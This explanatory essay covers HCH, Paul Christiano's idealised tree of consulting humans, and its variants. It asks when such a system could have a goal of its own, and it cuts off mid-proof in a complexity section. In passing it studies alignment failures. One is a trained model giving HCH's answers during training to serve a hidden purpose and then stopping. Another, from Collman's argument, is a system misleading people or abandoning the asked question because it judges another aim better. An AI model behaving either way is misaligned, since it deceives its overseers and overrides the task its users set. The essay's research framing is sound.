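# How communication and memory affect whether HCH acquires goals of its own

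## What HCH is and how its variants differ

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised system in which a human answers a question while able to consult copies of themselves who have the same ability. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, HCH serves as a target for question-answering systems, in that a trustworthy machine should give roughly the answers HCH would give. Nobody could build HCH, because it needs an unlimited supply of copies of one person. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the definition in January 2016 and later reposted it on the forum LessWrong, as paulfchristiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the recursive acronym.

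### Hugh and his machine

In Christiano's definition, a human named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. When Hugh asks it a question, he is in effect asking a copy of himself who also has a machine and can use it to ask another copy, and so on.

Suppose Hugh has an hour to decide whether his family should move to a town an hour from the city. That is too little time, so he splits the problem into three questions: how much the move would save or cost in a year, what the longer journey would do to his working week, and whether the town's schools are as good as his children's current ones. A separate copy of Hugh takes each question. The copy with the money question may ask further copies about rents, train fares and the price of a second car. Each copy returns its answer to whoever asked, and Hugh decides using the three answers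 he receives. Every copy has Hugh's knowledge and values but sees only the question it was given. The copy estimating train fares doesn't know that a house move is at stake unless whoever asked included that in the question. The original question and all the sub-questions that grow from it form a tree, and each copy at its place in the tree is called a participant.

The definition fits on one line. Write H(Q, M) for the answer the human gives to question Q with some question-answerer M to consult. HCH is then a function that satisfies

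HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

for every question Q. If every chain of sub-questions comes to an end, exactly one function does so, because one can work out the answers from the bottom of the tree upwards. If some chains never end, there may be many solutions. The simplest case is a Hugh who hands every question on unchanged: the equation shrinks to HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), and any answer at all satisfies it. Christiano conceded the point to a reader. If a bad solution exists, he replied, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

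Hugh's habits determine how the chains end. In a comment on the same post, Vaniver described a habit that works, in which Hugh answers whatever he can himself and divides only the questions that are too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from lemmas A, B and C, and ask for a proof of each separately. The copy given lemma A might need three smaller lemmas, one of which is easy enough to prove directly. Hugh could also attach a count of how many times a question has already been divided, or report that he could make no progress.

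Another commenter, Rafael Harth, observed that two settings remain open, the choice of human and how much time each copy has. A patient logician with a week per question would define a different system from a distracted teenager with five minutes. The time limit covers only a participant's own thinking. The definition assumes that each participant is frozen while the copies below it work, so waiting for a deep tree takes none of the top person's time.

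### Why anyone wanted the definition

Christiano wanted a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after thinking something through properly. In an earlier post he called this his "considered judgment" and defined it as what he would say after working for a few days with an oracle that could report his considered judgment on any other question. HCH is the same construction with a more convenient name. In 2016 Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but said it had many problems.

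HCH is appealing because its definition mentions only things a person actually does: read a question, ask others, and write an answer. A definition like "what Hugh would think if he were wiser" leaves open what "wiser" means and who decides. HCH replaces the wiser Hugh with a great many ordinary ones, which may or may not be a good replacement. An enormous organisation of Hughs might not reach the same verdict as one Hugh who had thought for ten thousand years, and nobody knows exactly what that long-lived Hugh would be like either.

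### Four variants

Vaniver noticed that different branches might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times, because participants communicate only up and down the tree, mostly when a copy starts work and when it finishes. Anything a copy learns is lost unless the copy includes it in its answer. People have proposed several solutions, each of which adds a new communication channel between participants.

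The fullest catalogue of variants is *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide cognitive work among many people. It starts from a human worker with 15 minutes per task and adds mechanisms one at a time. Some of these only save labour. Three channels change what kind of system HCH is: pointers, memory and messages.

A pointer is a short reference to data. A participant can pass it on without looking at the data. Without pointers, every message has to be written out in full, so no participant could receive the task in Ought's example, which is to sort a list of a million items. With pointers, Hugh can attach a 300-page survey of a house to his question, and the copy below can open the page about the roof or pass the whole survey to someone else unread.

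Memory means that what a participant writes remains stored after that participant has finished. In Ought's version, each participant records its question, sub-questions and reply in a workspace, which stays open for revision after the reply is sent. A later participant may improve the workspace, and if the reply changes, the system flags the workspace the question came from as out of date. A more radical version gives all participants one shared store that anyone can read and write to.

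In question-only HCH, a copy of Hugh is finished once he has reported the cost of moving. If Hugh then wants to know whether the figure included a second car, he must ask a new copy, who has never seen the calculation. In HCH with follow-up messages, he can ask the original copy, who still has the record of their exchange.

| Variant | What a participant can see | What it can keep | What it can send |
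|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | Its question and the answers to its own sub-questions, all in full text | Nothing once it has answered | Sub-questions down, one answer up |
| With pointers to data | The same, plus any data it chooses to open | Nothing of its own; the data it made lasts as long as someone holds a pointer to it | Questions and answers that contain pointers, opened or not |
| With shared or persistent memory | Its question, plus what earlier participants stored where it can look | Whatever it writes to the store | Questions and answers, and notes to anyone who later reads the store |
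| With messages between participants | Its question and any follow-up messages | The record of its conversations | Replies, follow-up messages, and pointers to other participants |

Most serious proposals combine these rows. Christiano, for example, assumed pointers when a reader asked for the hardest problem that a tree could solve with ten levels, ten queries per participant and a day for each participant. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. He guessed that such a tree could manage something in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, though he thought it hard to know and said that most people were less optimistic. The reader objected that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. The objection is fair, because nobody in the tree has studied for longer than a day. If the tree masters calculus at all,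 that mastery lies in how the participants are arranged and what they pass to one another.

### What people mean by "strong HCH"

Writers on HCH call the question-only version "weak HCH" and any richer version "strong HCH", but they disagree about what strong HCH adds.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes weak from strong HCH. Participants in weak HCH exchange finite strings of ordinary language. In strong HCH, the strings may also include pointers to any amount of further text, which may itself contain pointers. In neither version do participants address one another or change anything already written. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) proves that, in theory, weak HCH can reach problems solvable in exponential time and strong HCH can reach every problem a computer can decide.

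Ought lists pointers to data separately and credits Christiano's post "Strong HCH" with internal dialog, in which a participant can hold a pointer to another participant, send it follow-up messages, and pass the pointer to a third. When Hugh sends a message to the participant labelled @1, he gets back a reply and a new label, @2, for that participant as it stands after the exchange. The old @1 still exists unchanged, so somebody else who holds it can start a different conversation from the same point and will find no trace of Hugh's. Although participants converse, none of them can change what a participant they have no contact with sees, and each participant still learns only from messages that somebody chose to send it.

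The third usage is in Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which explains Christiano's programme. Zhu's strong HCH lets participants communicate directly and read and write a shared external memory. One participant can therefore affect another it has no contact with by changing what is in the memory. Zhu wanted the memory for tasks that need accumulated knowledge, such as building a rocket when Hugh has never learned calculus. He compared the participants to ants in a colony, each a worker in a larger thinking system. He said he was somewhat confused about the details.

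The FAQ is useful evidence of Christiano's views because he read it and called it a reasonable representation of them, after asking for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts. He also said he might have put many small points differently, so his endorsement does not establish whether he considered shared memory part of the definition. Ought's account is closer to the post that introduced the term.

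Christiano's own usage added to the confusion. According to Zhu, most people take plain "HCH" to mean the weak form, but Christiano had come to always use it for the strong one. A reader who learns the definition from the story of Hugh will therefore picture the wrong system when reading Christiano's later work. An argument about "HCH" that relies on participants forgetting everything once they have answered may be sound for the system in the 2016 post but fail for the one Christiano meant two years later.

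### The ideal and the systems trained to imitate it

Nobody can run HCH, so it is relevant to real machines only through approximations, of which Christiano defined three. In the first, HCHᴾ, a prediction algorithm P predicts how a human assisted by HCHᴾ itself would answer. In the second, max-HCHᴬ, a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which learns by trial and reward, searches for the output that a human assisted by max-HCHᴬ would rate most highly. The third replaces P with a prediction market.

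HCHᴾ is different from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH directly, P would have to predict the outcome of the entire ideal tree. In HCHᴾ, P predicts only what one human would say with help from P's own imperfect predictions. The resulting predictions are worse, but the system is much easier to build. A parallel version of the post, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, gives the practical reason to accept worse predictions in reinforcement learning. A system that maximised the score HCH itself would assign seems more likely to act well, but no one can supply those scores as feedback, and ordinary training methods need them to learn.

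*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training procedure called iterated amplification. A model X starts out answering at random. A human answers questions with several copies of X as assistants, and X learns to predict the answers they produce together. At first the assistants are useless, so X learns only what the human can answer alone. Once the assistants can answer those simple questions, the human can use their help to answer slightly harder ones, X learns these too, and the cycle repeats. The paper tested the procedure on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a fixed algorithm in place of the human. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The experiments show that the training loop can be stable, but they don't test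 whether people can break up interesting real tasks in this way, as the paper acknowledges.

Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the result "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of the human. It resembles the team in the answers it gives. Training discards the tree, and the finished model may treat a problem as a whole, in a way that doesn't correspond to any division into sub-questions. A rule about what participants may send or remember therefore applies to the ideal and to the teams that generate the training data, but it doesn't directly limit what happens inside the trained model.

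An unwanted goal could come from HCH itself or from the training meant to approximate it, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats these separately. With infinite data, an infinitely large model and endless training, a model trained to imitate a human assisted by that same model would end up as HCH. Outer alignment concerns whether we should like what HCH does, while inner alignment concerns whether a real, finite training run produces a model that is trying to imitate HCH at all. Even if every Hugh in the ideal tree acted faultlessly, a model could give HCH's answers throughout training because it had worked out that doing so served some purpose of its own, and stop afterwards.

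HCH itself could also pursue something bad. A perfectly faithful imitation would then pursue it too, and checking the model for goals that differ from HCH's would find nothing wrong. Hubinger hopes that, because HCH consists entirely of humans whose conduct we can influence, all of its power to steer towards outcomes will come from those humans, and none from ideas that spread through the tree because people tend to pass them on. Whether this is true depends on how a vast number of limited conversations combine, and the good character of the people involved is not enough to establish it. Even if every copy of Hugh is honest and careful, and wants only to help whoever asked, the system they make up might still pursue something that none of them wants.

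## What it means for the whole system to have a goal

Suppose thousands of people ask a tree of Hughs about houses, schools and insurance, and surprisingly many of the answers advise them to come back with another question before they act. Hugh might just be a cautious man, and each copy of him hedges out of habit. He might enjoy being consulted. Or the answers might be steering people back to the tree although no copy of Hugh wants that or has noticed it. Only in the last case would the system have a goal that belongs to nobody in it. To recognise that case, we need a definition of "goal" that doesn't depend on finding a person who has it.

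As a working definition, a system has a goal when it produces its outputs because they tend to bring about some outcome, and would produce different outputs if those were better at bringing it about. If no participant has that goal, the system shows emergent agency. Three tests make this definition more precise, but they can give different results for a system like HCH.

### Predicting the tree as if it had a goal

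The most permissive test of whether a system has a goal comes from Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. You treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett contrasts this with predicting from the laws of physics, or from the assumption that a thing will do what it was designed to do. The design is enough to predict when an alarm clock will ring. With a chess computer, it is easier to suppose that it knows it would lose a rook if it took your knight, and that it doesn't want to lose the rook. For Dennett, any system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

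Many things meet this standard. Dennett applies the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground and sometimes being tricked into a worse one. HCH meets it too, since we can predict the tree's answers well by assuming that it wants to give Hugh's best answer. But we can also predict them well just by knowing what the tree is for. A hypothesis that the tree has a goal nobody chose for it must improve on such predictions. For example, assuming that the tree wants people to return must predict its answers more accurately than assuming only that every Hugh is honest and rather cautious. If Hugh hedges just as much when hedging sends people to a solicitor instead of back to the tree, the extra assumption doesn't improve the prediction.

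The philosopher Christian List accepts the test but reads it differently from Dennett. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) treats successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. On this view, it makes sense to look inside the system. This is possible with HCH, at least in principle, because a run leaves a full transcript of its questions, sub-questions and answers.

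### When a group is an agent

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book as giving three conditions that are necessary and together sufficient for agency: states that represent how things are, states that motivate, and a capacity to process both and act on them. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) applies these conditions to firms, courts and states. Working together does not by itself make a group an agent. When workers strike or villagers provide a public good, the agents are still the individual workers and villagers. Likewise, a million Hughs cooperating on one question are not a group agent unless the tree itself has states that function as beliefs and desires.

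A group can hold a view that no member holds. Suppose three copies of Hugh, who have each read different evidence, must decide together whether the family should move house. They all agree that the family should move only if the cost, the journey and the schools are all acceptable.

| | Cost acceptable? | Journey acceptable? | Schools acceptable? | Should they move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
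| Copy B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the copies vote on the conclusion, they stay, but if they vote on the three reasons and draw the conclusion that follows, they move, even though every copy opposes moving. List cites formal results showing that the problem is general. A group cannot always keep its views consistent if it derives each one from its members' views on that same matter.

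HCH works in much the second way, because it sends the reasons to separate copies and assembles a conclusion from what they report. But the Hugh at the top reads the reports and will normally come to believe the conclusion himself, so somebody in the tree holds it. Even a verdict that nobody in the tree held would be only a belief, not a motivational state. A motivational state would have to keep pushing later verdicts the same way, so that the tree's advice to family after family was to move, regardless of what the copies reported about their trains and schools.

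There is also an objection to treating even committees as agents. If copy A knows how the votes will be used, it can vote "no" on the cost and stop the move. An observer can then predict the group only by working out what each member wants, so it is no longer useful to talk about the group's own beliefs. This objection is weaker against HCH because the copies start with the same values and, in the question-only version, often cannot tell what their answers will be used for.

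### Changing what the answers do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses an experiment instead of prediction to identify agents. It defines them as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent, because the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

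Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

against 0.30 if it heads left. Now move the cheese, so that it lies to the right with probability only 0.1, and let the mouse find this out over repeated trials. The two figures change places, and a mouse that wants cheese starts heading left. The experiment can also show what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means.

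The same could be done with the tree that keeps telling people to come back. Suppose alarming answers bring people back in one town and reassuring answers do in another, and the tree can get information about this. If its answers become more alarming in the first town and more soothing in the second, even where further questions can't help anybody, they are adjusting to whatever brings people back. If it hedges identically in both towns, the hedging is a habit, like the rock.

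HCH as Christiano defined it is a fixed function from questions to answers, so if the effects of an answer change, HCH still gives the same answer unless the question or Hugh's knowledge also changes. Kenton and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a thermostat. An installed thermostat wouldn't adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, so by itself it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. They think one often has to include the creation process to detect goal-directed behaviour.

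Another of their examples is closer to the worry about HCH. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an "actor" takes the action the critic rates highest. The critic's goal is to estimate accurately, and the actor's goal is to get a high rating from the critic. Together they steer the world towards reward, so a whole can aim at something that neither part aims at. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram that omits the actor, treating it as a mere mechanism, leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Two copies of Hugh could form such a pair if one honestly estimated and the other dutifully picked the highest estimate. But an engineer chose the reward in the learning system, and somebody or something would have to supply it in the tree.

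The method groups decisions into agents by the outcomes they serve, so it wrongly counts a human and a robot with the same objective as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues list this as a failure to fix in later work. It is a particular problem for HCH because copies of Hugh all share Hugh's objectives, so the method would count the whole tree as one agent even if nothing had gone wrong.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

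The experiment gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, went back to Dennett's idea and turned it into a number. They compare two ways of predicting a system, one that supposes it is pursuing a given goal with some degree of skill and one that guesses at random among its options. For a single choice D among n options, made after observing O, the score is

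max over m of the average of [ log m(D | O) − log(1/n) ],

where each m is a model of a goal-seeker at one level of competence. For each level, the model is the most random behaviour that does that well, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. A mouse that heads for visible cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, a mouse that always does scores 0.69, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. So does any system whose choices cannot affect the outcome in question.

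In a small simulated grid with a cliff and wind, the score fell as the actions became more random. It also fell as the target grew larger, even for a player who played perfectly, because many ways of behaving reach a large target, so reaching it is weak evidence of aiming for it. "People come back to the tree" is a large target, since plenty of honest advice would bring people back.

A tree outputs only text. If we treat that text as the outcome, any system that always gives the same answer to the same question gets the top score, because some goal ranks exactly that text first. MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model this way, and the warning applies equally to HCH. We have to measure how the answers affect something else. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, and the nearer one accounts for the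 whole statistical link, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. HCH's answers affect the world through the person who reads them, so an examiner who suspects a distant aim can begin with what readers do next, taking the question into account, instead of trying to trace the consequences for years.

A low score wouldn't show that the tree has no goal, because the examiner may have measured the wrong thing. The score also depends on the circumstances in which one observes the system, and computing it may be impractical for large systems. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of the causal experiment also depends on what one chooses to look at. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the point to an agent's boundaries, arguing that nearly every agent has several plausible ones. With HCH, one could draw the boundary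 around a single run, around many runs and whatever they leave behind, or around all that plus the people who decide which answers to keep and reuse. A wide boundary may contain an agent where a narrow one contains none, as with the thermostat and its designers. Anyone who claims that HCH has a goal should therefore specify which boundary they are using.

### Whose goal is it?

The tests detect goals, but none of them shows whether a goal is emergent, because a tree can also serve a goal that somebody in it holds or has asked for.

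Suppose Hugh asks the tree how a ruthless seller would reply to each offer he might make for a house. The copies work out the replies that would get the most money from him. The replies would change if the seller's costs did, so the behaviour passes the causal test for a goal that is directly against Hugh's interests. But this is emulation, because Hugh's question supplied the goal, the copies know they are playing a seller, and Hugh reads the result as a forecast. How much of an agent a tree can emulate in this way depends on what it can compute, which the next section covers.

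The tree may also act on Hugh's own goals. An essay by David Udell presented HCH as a trustworthy tool that makes a serious effort to answer the question and then stops. Joe Collman replied that HCH is an agent simply because Hugh is one. He argued that HCH will do what Hugh would do with enormous resources for thinking, and that Hugh would not always answer the question.

Collman's example is deliberately contrived. Hugh is asked "What is the capital of France?" but knows that writing "42" will save the world and that writing anything else will doom it. Any decent Hugh writes "42", and so does an HCH that works exactly as intended. That HCH fails at the task because it shares our values. Collman concludes that HCH responds to text with text, and that whether it answers the question depends on what Hugh thinks best.

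He thinks this is more likely to happen when the question is badly chosen. If answering it correctly would do a little good and answering some other question would do a thousand times more, a Hugh who cares about the world will answer the other question. For the same reason, we can't infer from Hugh's refusal to manipulate people that HCH will refuse too. A trillion dollars might change what a person does without changing his values, and the HCH tree gives Hugh a comparable increase in thinking. He might, for example, mislead us because he believed there was no time to persuade us honestly.

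Udell answered that the plan only calls for HCH to be a first research assistant, "meek" enough to work on whatever people ask, including questions that are plainly not the best ones. People would use it to design a better system later. He wasn't sure whether such an assistant should count as an agent or a tool. Collman agreed that a meek assistant would be fine but had seen no argument that this method would produce one. The reason to trust the system is that it imitates the human, and it would have to stop imitating him whenever he would stray from the task and it was supposed to stay on it. Rejecting answers that stray wouldn't help much either, since a Hugh who still wanted to get "42" across would look for a permitted way to do it.

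Collman's conclusion follows in the France example, but the example depends on what Hugh knows. A copy far down a question-only tree who receives only a question about France doesn't know that "42" would save anyone, and will write "Paris". So the danger grows with how much participants can find out about their situation and how their answers will be used. Udell could also have his meek assistant if he could find a meek Hugh who sticks to the task even when he thinks he knows better. Such a person might be hard to find, and we might not want him in an emergency. Either way, the goal is Hugh's, so the remedy is to choose or instruct him differently. Closing a channel between participants would only make him less effective.

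HCH has emergent agency when its answers steer towards some outcome, nobody asked for an emulation, and every participant, if told of the outcome, would sincerely deny having aimed at it. This excludes the seller's tactics, which Hugh requested, and "42", which Hugh would readily admit to aiming at.

Cases in which a message manipulates Hugh are hard to classify. Udell's essay mentions a question that contains a sound proof that the reader will be tortured forever unless he replies in a certain way. Hugh doesn't share the goal he is serving if he complies out of fear, but if an argument has converted him, he does share it, so by the definition his new goal is not emergent, even if the original Hugh would have been appalled by it. But whatever keeps producing such messages, and adjusts them until they work, may have a goal that nobody holds. The main candidates are ideas that spread through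 the tree by selection, which a later section discusses.

### Hard cases

Ned Block, a philosopher who criticised purely behavioural accounts of the mind, imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an immense table. If questions have a maximum length, one could write out all of HCH as such a table. Dennett's strategy works exactly as well for predicting the table as for predicting the tree. But the table does not meet List's conditions, because nothing in it functions as a belief or a desire, and it fails the causal test, because its entries never change. Any goals the tree had would have shaped the entries when they were filled in. A table copied from a tree that steered its readers would therefore still steer them, so finding that a system is not an agent does not guarantee that it is safe.

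A company whose staff all dislike its policy is more like the feared version of HCH. Everyone at a telephone company, including the directors, might hate the rule that calls must last under four minutes, yet enforce it because the next person's targets depend on it. The rule serves a goal of the company's if the company would drop it once short calls stopped being profitable, but it is only inertia if it would survive anyway because nobody has the authority to abolish it. List notes that disagreement among members doesn't count against a group's agency so long as we need that agency to explain what the group does. Unlike employees, though, copies of Hugh have no wages to protect, so only what they read could hold them to a policy they dislike.

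A company can also do great harm without aiming at it. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List argues that the company itself should bear responsibility. But neither the company nor anyone in it was trying to sink a ship. If the bad procedures had happened to do no damage, neither would have looked for another way to cause it. A tree of careful people can produce disastrous answers in the same way, and that would be a different kind of failure from emergent agency.

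An ant colony can find the shorter of two routes to food without any ant comparing them. Foraging ants lay scent that other ants follow, and the shorter route collects scent faster because ants complete it more often. When the food runs out, ants stop renewing the trail and it fades. The colony passes the causal test, though imperfectly, since a colony with a strong trail along a poor route can be slow to take up a better one. The nearest thing it has to a map is the scent on the ground. Alex Zhu compared the participants in HCH with a shared memory to ants, which suggests inspecting what the participants write as well as what they think.

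Block also imagined the population of China running a mind. Each person has a two-way radio and a few simple instructions about which signal to send on receiving which, and together they reproduce the organisation of one person's mind and control an artificial body. Block doubted that the nation would have conscious experiences, and used this as an objection to the theory that a mind is nothing more than such an organisation. The tests of agency don't depend on experience, and the nation passes all three. If the person it reproduces wants tea, the body will fetch tea, even if nobody with a radio wants any. In HCH, the same computation would be emulation if the participants knew what they were running and had agreed to it. It would be emergent agency if they were following rules whose purpose they couldn't see. The behaviour would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding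 out what the participants knew.

### What to look for in each variant

We can apply this to a particular arrangement of channels by looking for five ingredients. A pattern in the tree with all five could pursue a goal in the full sense, while removing one usually leaves something weaker, such as a habit or a single bad answer.

- A stored goal. Something has to last from one decision to the next and keep favouring the same outcome. It could be a sentence that participants copy into their sub-questions, or a rule about which answers to keep, and nobody need recognise it as a goal.
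- A model of the world. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this a condition of agency, as a capacity to represent how actions relate to outcomes. Hugh has an excellent one in his head, which a pattern can draw on merely by asking him what would happen if the reader received a certain answer.
- Choice by expected effects. The pattern has to favour one message over another because of what it will bring about. When Hugh predicts how a reader would react and then writes what is true regardless, the model is there but this ingredient is missing.
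- Feedback. News of what earlier answers achieved must reach later decisions. A system can carry out one well-made plan without it, and a question may itself contain the news, but a pattern that never learns the result can't correct its course.
- A route to the outside world. Somebody must read the answer and act on it, or the tree must affect things some other way. By the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, goal-directedness towards an outcome that the system cannot influence is exactly zero.

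For a system to have a goal, its parts also have to be connected. A public library has manifestos, maps, records of what happened and thousands of readers who act on what they read, but it has no goal of its own because nothing in it selects the next book based on what the last one achieved. In a tree, the connections are the messages and stored notes that participants exchange, so the tree might meet all the requirements for having a goal under one arrangement of messages and notes but not under another, even with the same Hugh and the same knowledge.

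## What a question-only tree can carry out

Question-only HCH, also called weak HCH, has fewer connections between participants than any other variant. The whole tree is a function from questions to answers. If Hugh is deterministic, two copies who receive the same question will give the same answer, wherever they are in the tree. A copy's level can affect its answer only if somebody has written the level into the question. Asking again is pointless, because any mistake in the first answer will also appear in the second. If Hugh tosses coins, repeated questions can get different answers, but the copies still can't find out how one another's coins landed.

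A copy can't tell the others working for the same parent what it has found. The Hugh above them can pass it on, but only in a question he hasn't asked yet. So any information that has to carry over from one participant to the next, which computer scientists call state, must be written in the questions and answers.

Researchers now build language models that work similarly. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) gave a model two commands, one to call a copy of itself and one to return an answer. When the copy returns, its working disappears and the parent receives only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the copy as a new instance with the same weights and only the subproblem in its context. This is close to weak HCH with a language model in Hugh's place, so we can learn something about the tree from theorems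 about these models.

A question-only tree can pursue a goal over many steps if the goal is in the text, even though participants forget everything once they have answered.

### A marker that moves from 3 to 7

Hugh receives this question: "The marker is at 3 and the target is 7. If the marker is at the target, answer with its position. Otherwise, move it one place closer and ask this question again with the new position." Since 4 is closer to 7 than 2 is, he asks a copy the same question with 4 in place of 3. That copy asks about 5, the next about 6, and the next about 7. The last copy answers "7", and the others pass the answer back up. None of the five participants does anything harder than compare two numbers.

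This chain has every ingredient of a goal-seeker except a way to affect the outside world, since the marker exists only on paper. The stored goal is the phrase "the target is 7", which each copy writes out for the next. Hugh's knowledge of the number line serves as the model of the world, and he picks each move by where it would leave the marker. The next question gives the marker's new position, which serves as feedback. The chain also passes the causal test, because if we change the target to 1, the marker goes down instead of up.

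Now suppose that a gust of wind blows the marker back two places the first time it reaches 6. The positions become 3, 4, 5, 6, 4, 5, 6, 7, so the chain still reaches 7. But each question also has to state whether the gust has already blown. Otherwise, the copy who sees the marker at 6 for the second time gets the same question as the copy who saw it there before, and moves it back again. The chain would then repeat forever, which is the same kind of problem as self-confirming answers. In this variant, the text therefore has to hold the memory of an emulated agent's surroundings as well as the agent's own.

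A user could give the tree a connection to the world, which it otherwise lacks, by moving a real marker as the tree advises and then asking again from wherever it ended up. Only the user would know the marker's position between questions, so any agent that persisted through the whole process would include the user. Within a single run, the tree has no information about the world beyond the original question and what Hugh already knew.

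The marker example is a case of emulation, because whoever wrote "the target is 7" supplied the goal. The copies in the middle know less than that person did. For example, the copy whose question puts the marker at 5 knows that the marker is supposed to go to 7, but not who wants it there or why.

### Carrying the whole memory in every question

The marker's memory is a single number. A more capable agent can run the same way if each question contains everything the agent remembers. A copy of Hugh reads the memory, works out one step, and passes on the updated memory. Hubinger used this method in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* to prove that weak HCH can solve every problem in the complexity class PSPACE.

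The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that can run any program. It has a long tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the new state, and whether the head moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays put. The machine stops when it reaches a state that means "accept" or "reject".

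PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of tape. If the problem takes n symbols to write down, the machine may use up to n², n³ or some other fixed power of n cells, and any amount of time. Hubinger replaces Hugh with a procedure H that takes only polynomial time. When H consults the rest of the tree, only writing the question and reading the reply count toward its time. Its questions and answers therefore have polynomial length.

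Take any problem in PSPACE and a machine T that solves it. Let p be the particular case to decide. Every participant knows T's table of rules and follows two instructions:

1. If the question is just p, ask about p with T in its starting state and a blank tape, and return the answer.
2. If the question is p together with a state, a tape and a head position, carry out one step of T. If T stops, answer "accept" or "reject". If it doesn't, ask about the new state, tape and head position, and return the answer.

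Each participant has little to do, because the tape never grows too long to copy. We can check that the answers are right by working backwards from the end. If T is one step from stopping, the participant sees the verdict directly. If T is two steps from stopping, the participant carries out one step and asks a copy, who sees the verdict directly. The same argument extends to any number of steps.

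In this method the tree is a chain, with one question for each step of T. The chain can be very long even if every question is short. A machine with 10 states and 20 cells, each containing 0 or 1, has 10 × 20 × 2²⁰ possible arrangements of state, head and tape, which is about 210 million. If it returned to an earlier arrangement it would repeat forever, so a machine that stops must do so within about 210 million steps. For the same reason, every problem in PSPACE can be solved in at most exponential time.

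Hugh could use a chain like this to think about the house move for a year. Each copy would work for an hour, revise twenty pages of notes and hand them to the next copy. But the chain could never do more than one tireless Hugh with a twenty-page notebook, because anything that doesn't fit in the notes is lost. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that a system that keeps all its reasoning in a single context can solve only what a machine with about that much tape can solve, however well it summarises and discards. A tree therefore has to branch to solve more than a chain can.

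### Recomputing the past

Hubinger's original list put weak HCH no higher than PSPACE. A commenter sketched a proof that it could do more, and Hubinger, who replied that he was already preparing one, published his on 22 July 2020. His proof shows that weak HCH reaches EXP, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where p is a polynomial and n is the length of the input. EXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists widely believe that it is larger. One of the hardest problems in EXP is deciding which player can force a win from a given Go position on a board of any size.

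A machine that runs for an exponential number of steps can fill an exponential amount of tape, which is far too much to write in a question. Participants can instead ask about one cell at one step and work out the answer from the step before.

The marker can move this way too. Hugh receives the question "If a marker starts at 3 and moves one place towards 7 at each step, where is it after four steps?" He asks a copy where it is after three steps, that copy asks another where it is after two, and so on down to zero. The copy asked about zero steps answers "3". The copies above it answer 4, 5 and 6 in turn, and Hugh answers 7. The questions contain the number of steps, but the marker's current position appears only in the answers.

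For a Turing machine, participants ask three kinds of question. One is p itself, the case to decide. Another is p:i, which asks what state the machine is in after step i and what symbol is under its head. The last is p:i:j, which asks what symbol is j cells to the right of the head after step i, or to the left if j is negative. Participants answer them like this:

1. For p, work out a number of steps by which the machine must have stopped, ask p:i for that number, and report whether the state is "accept" or "reject". It doesn't matter if the number is too high, since a stopped machine stays as it is.
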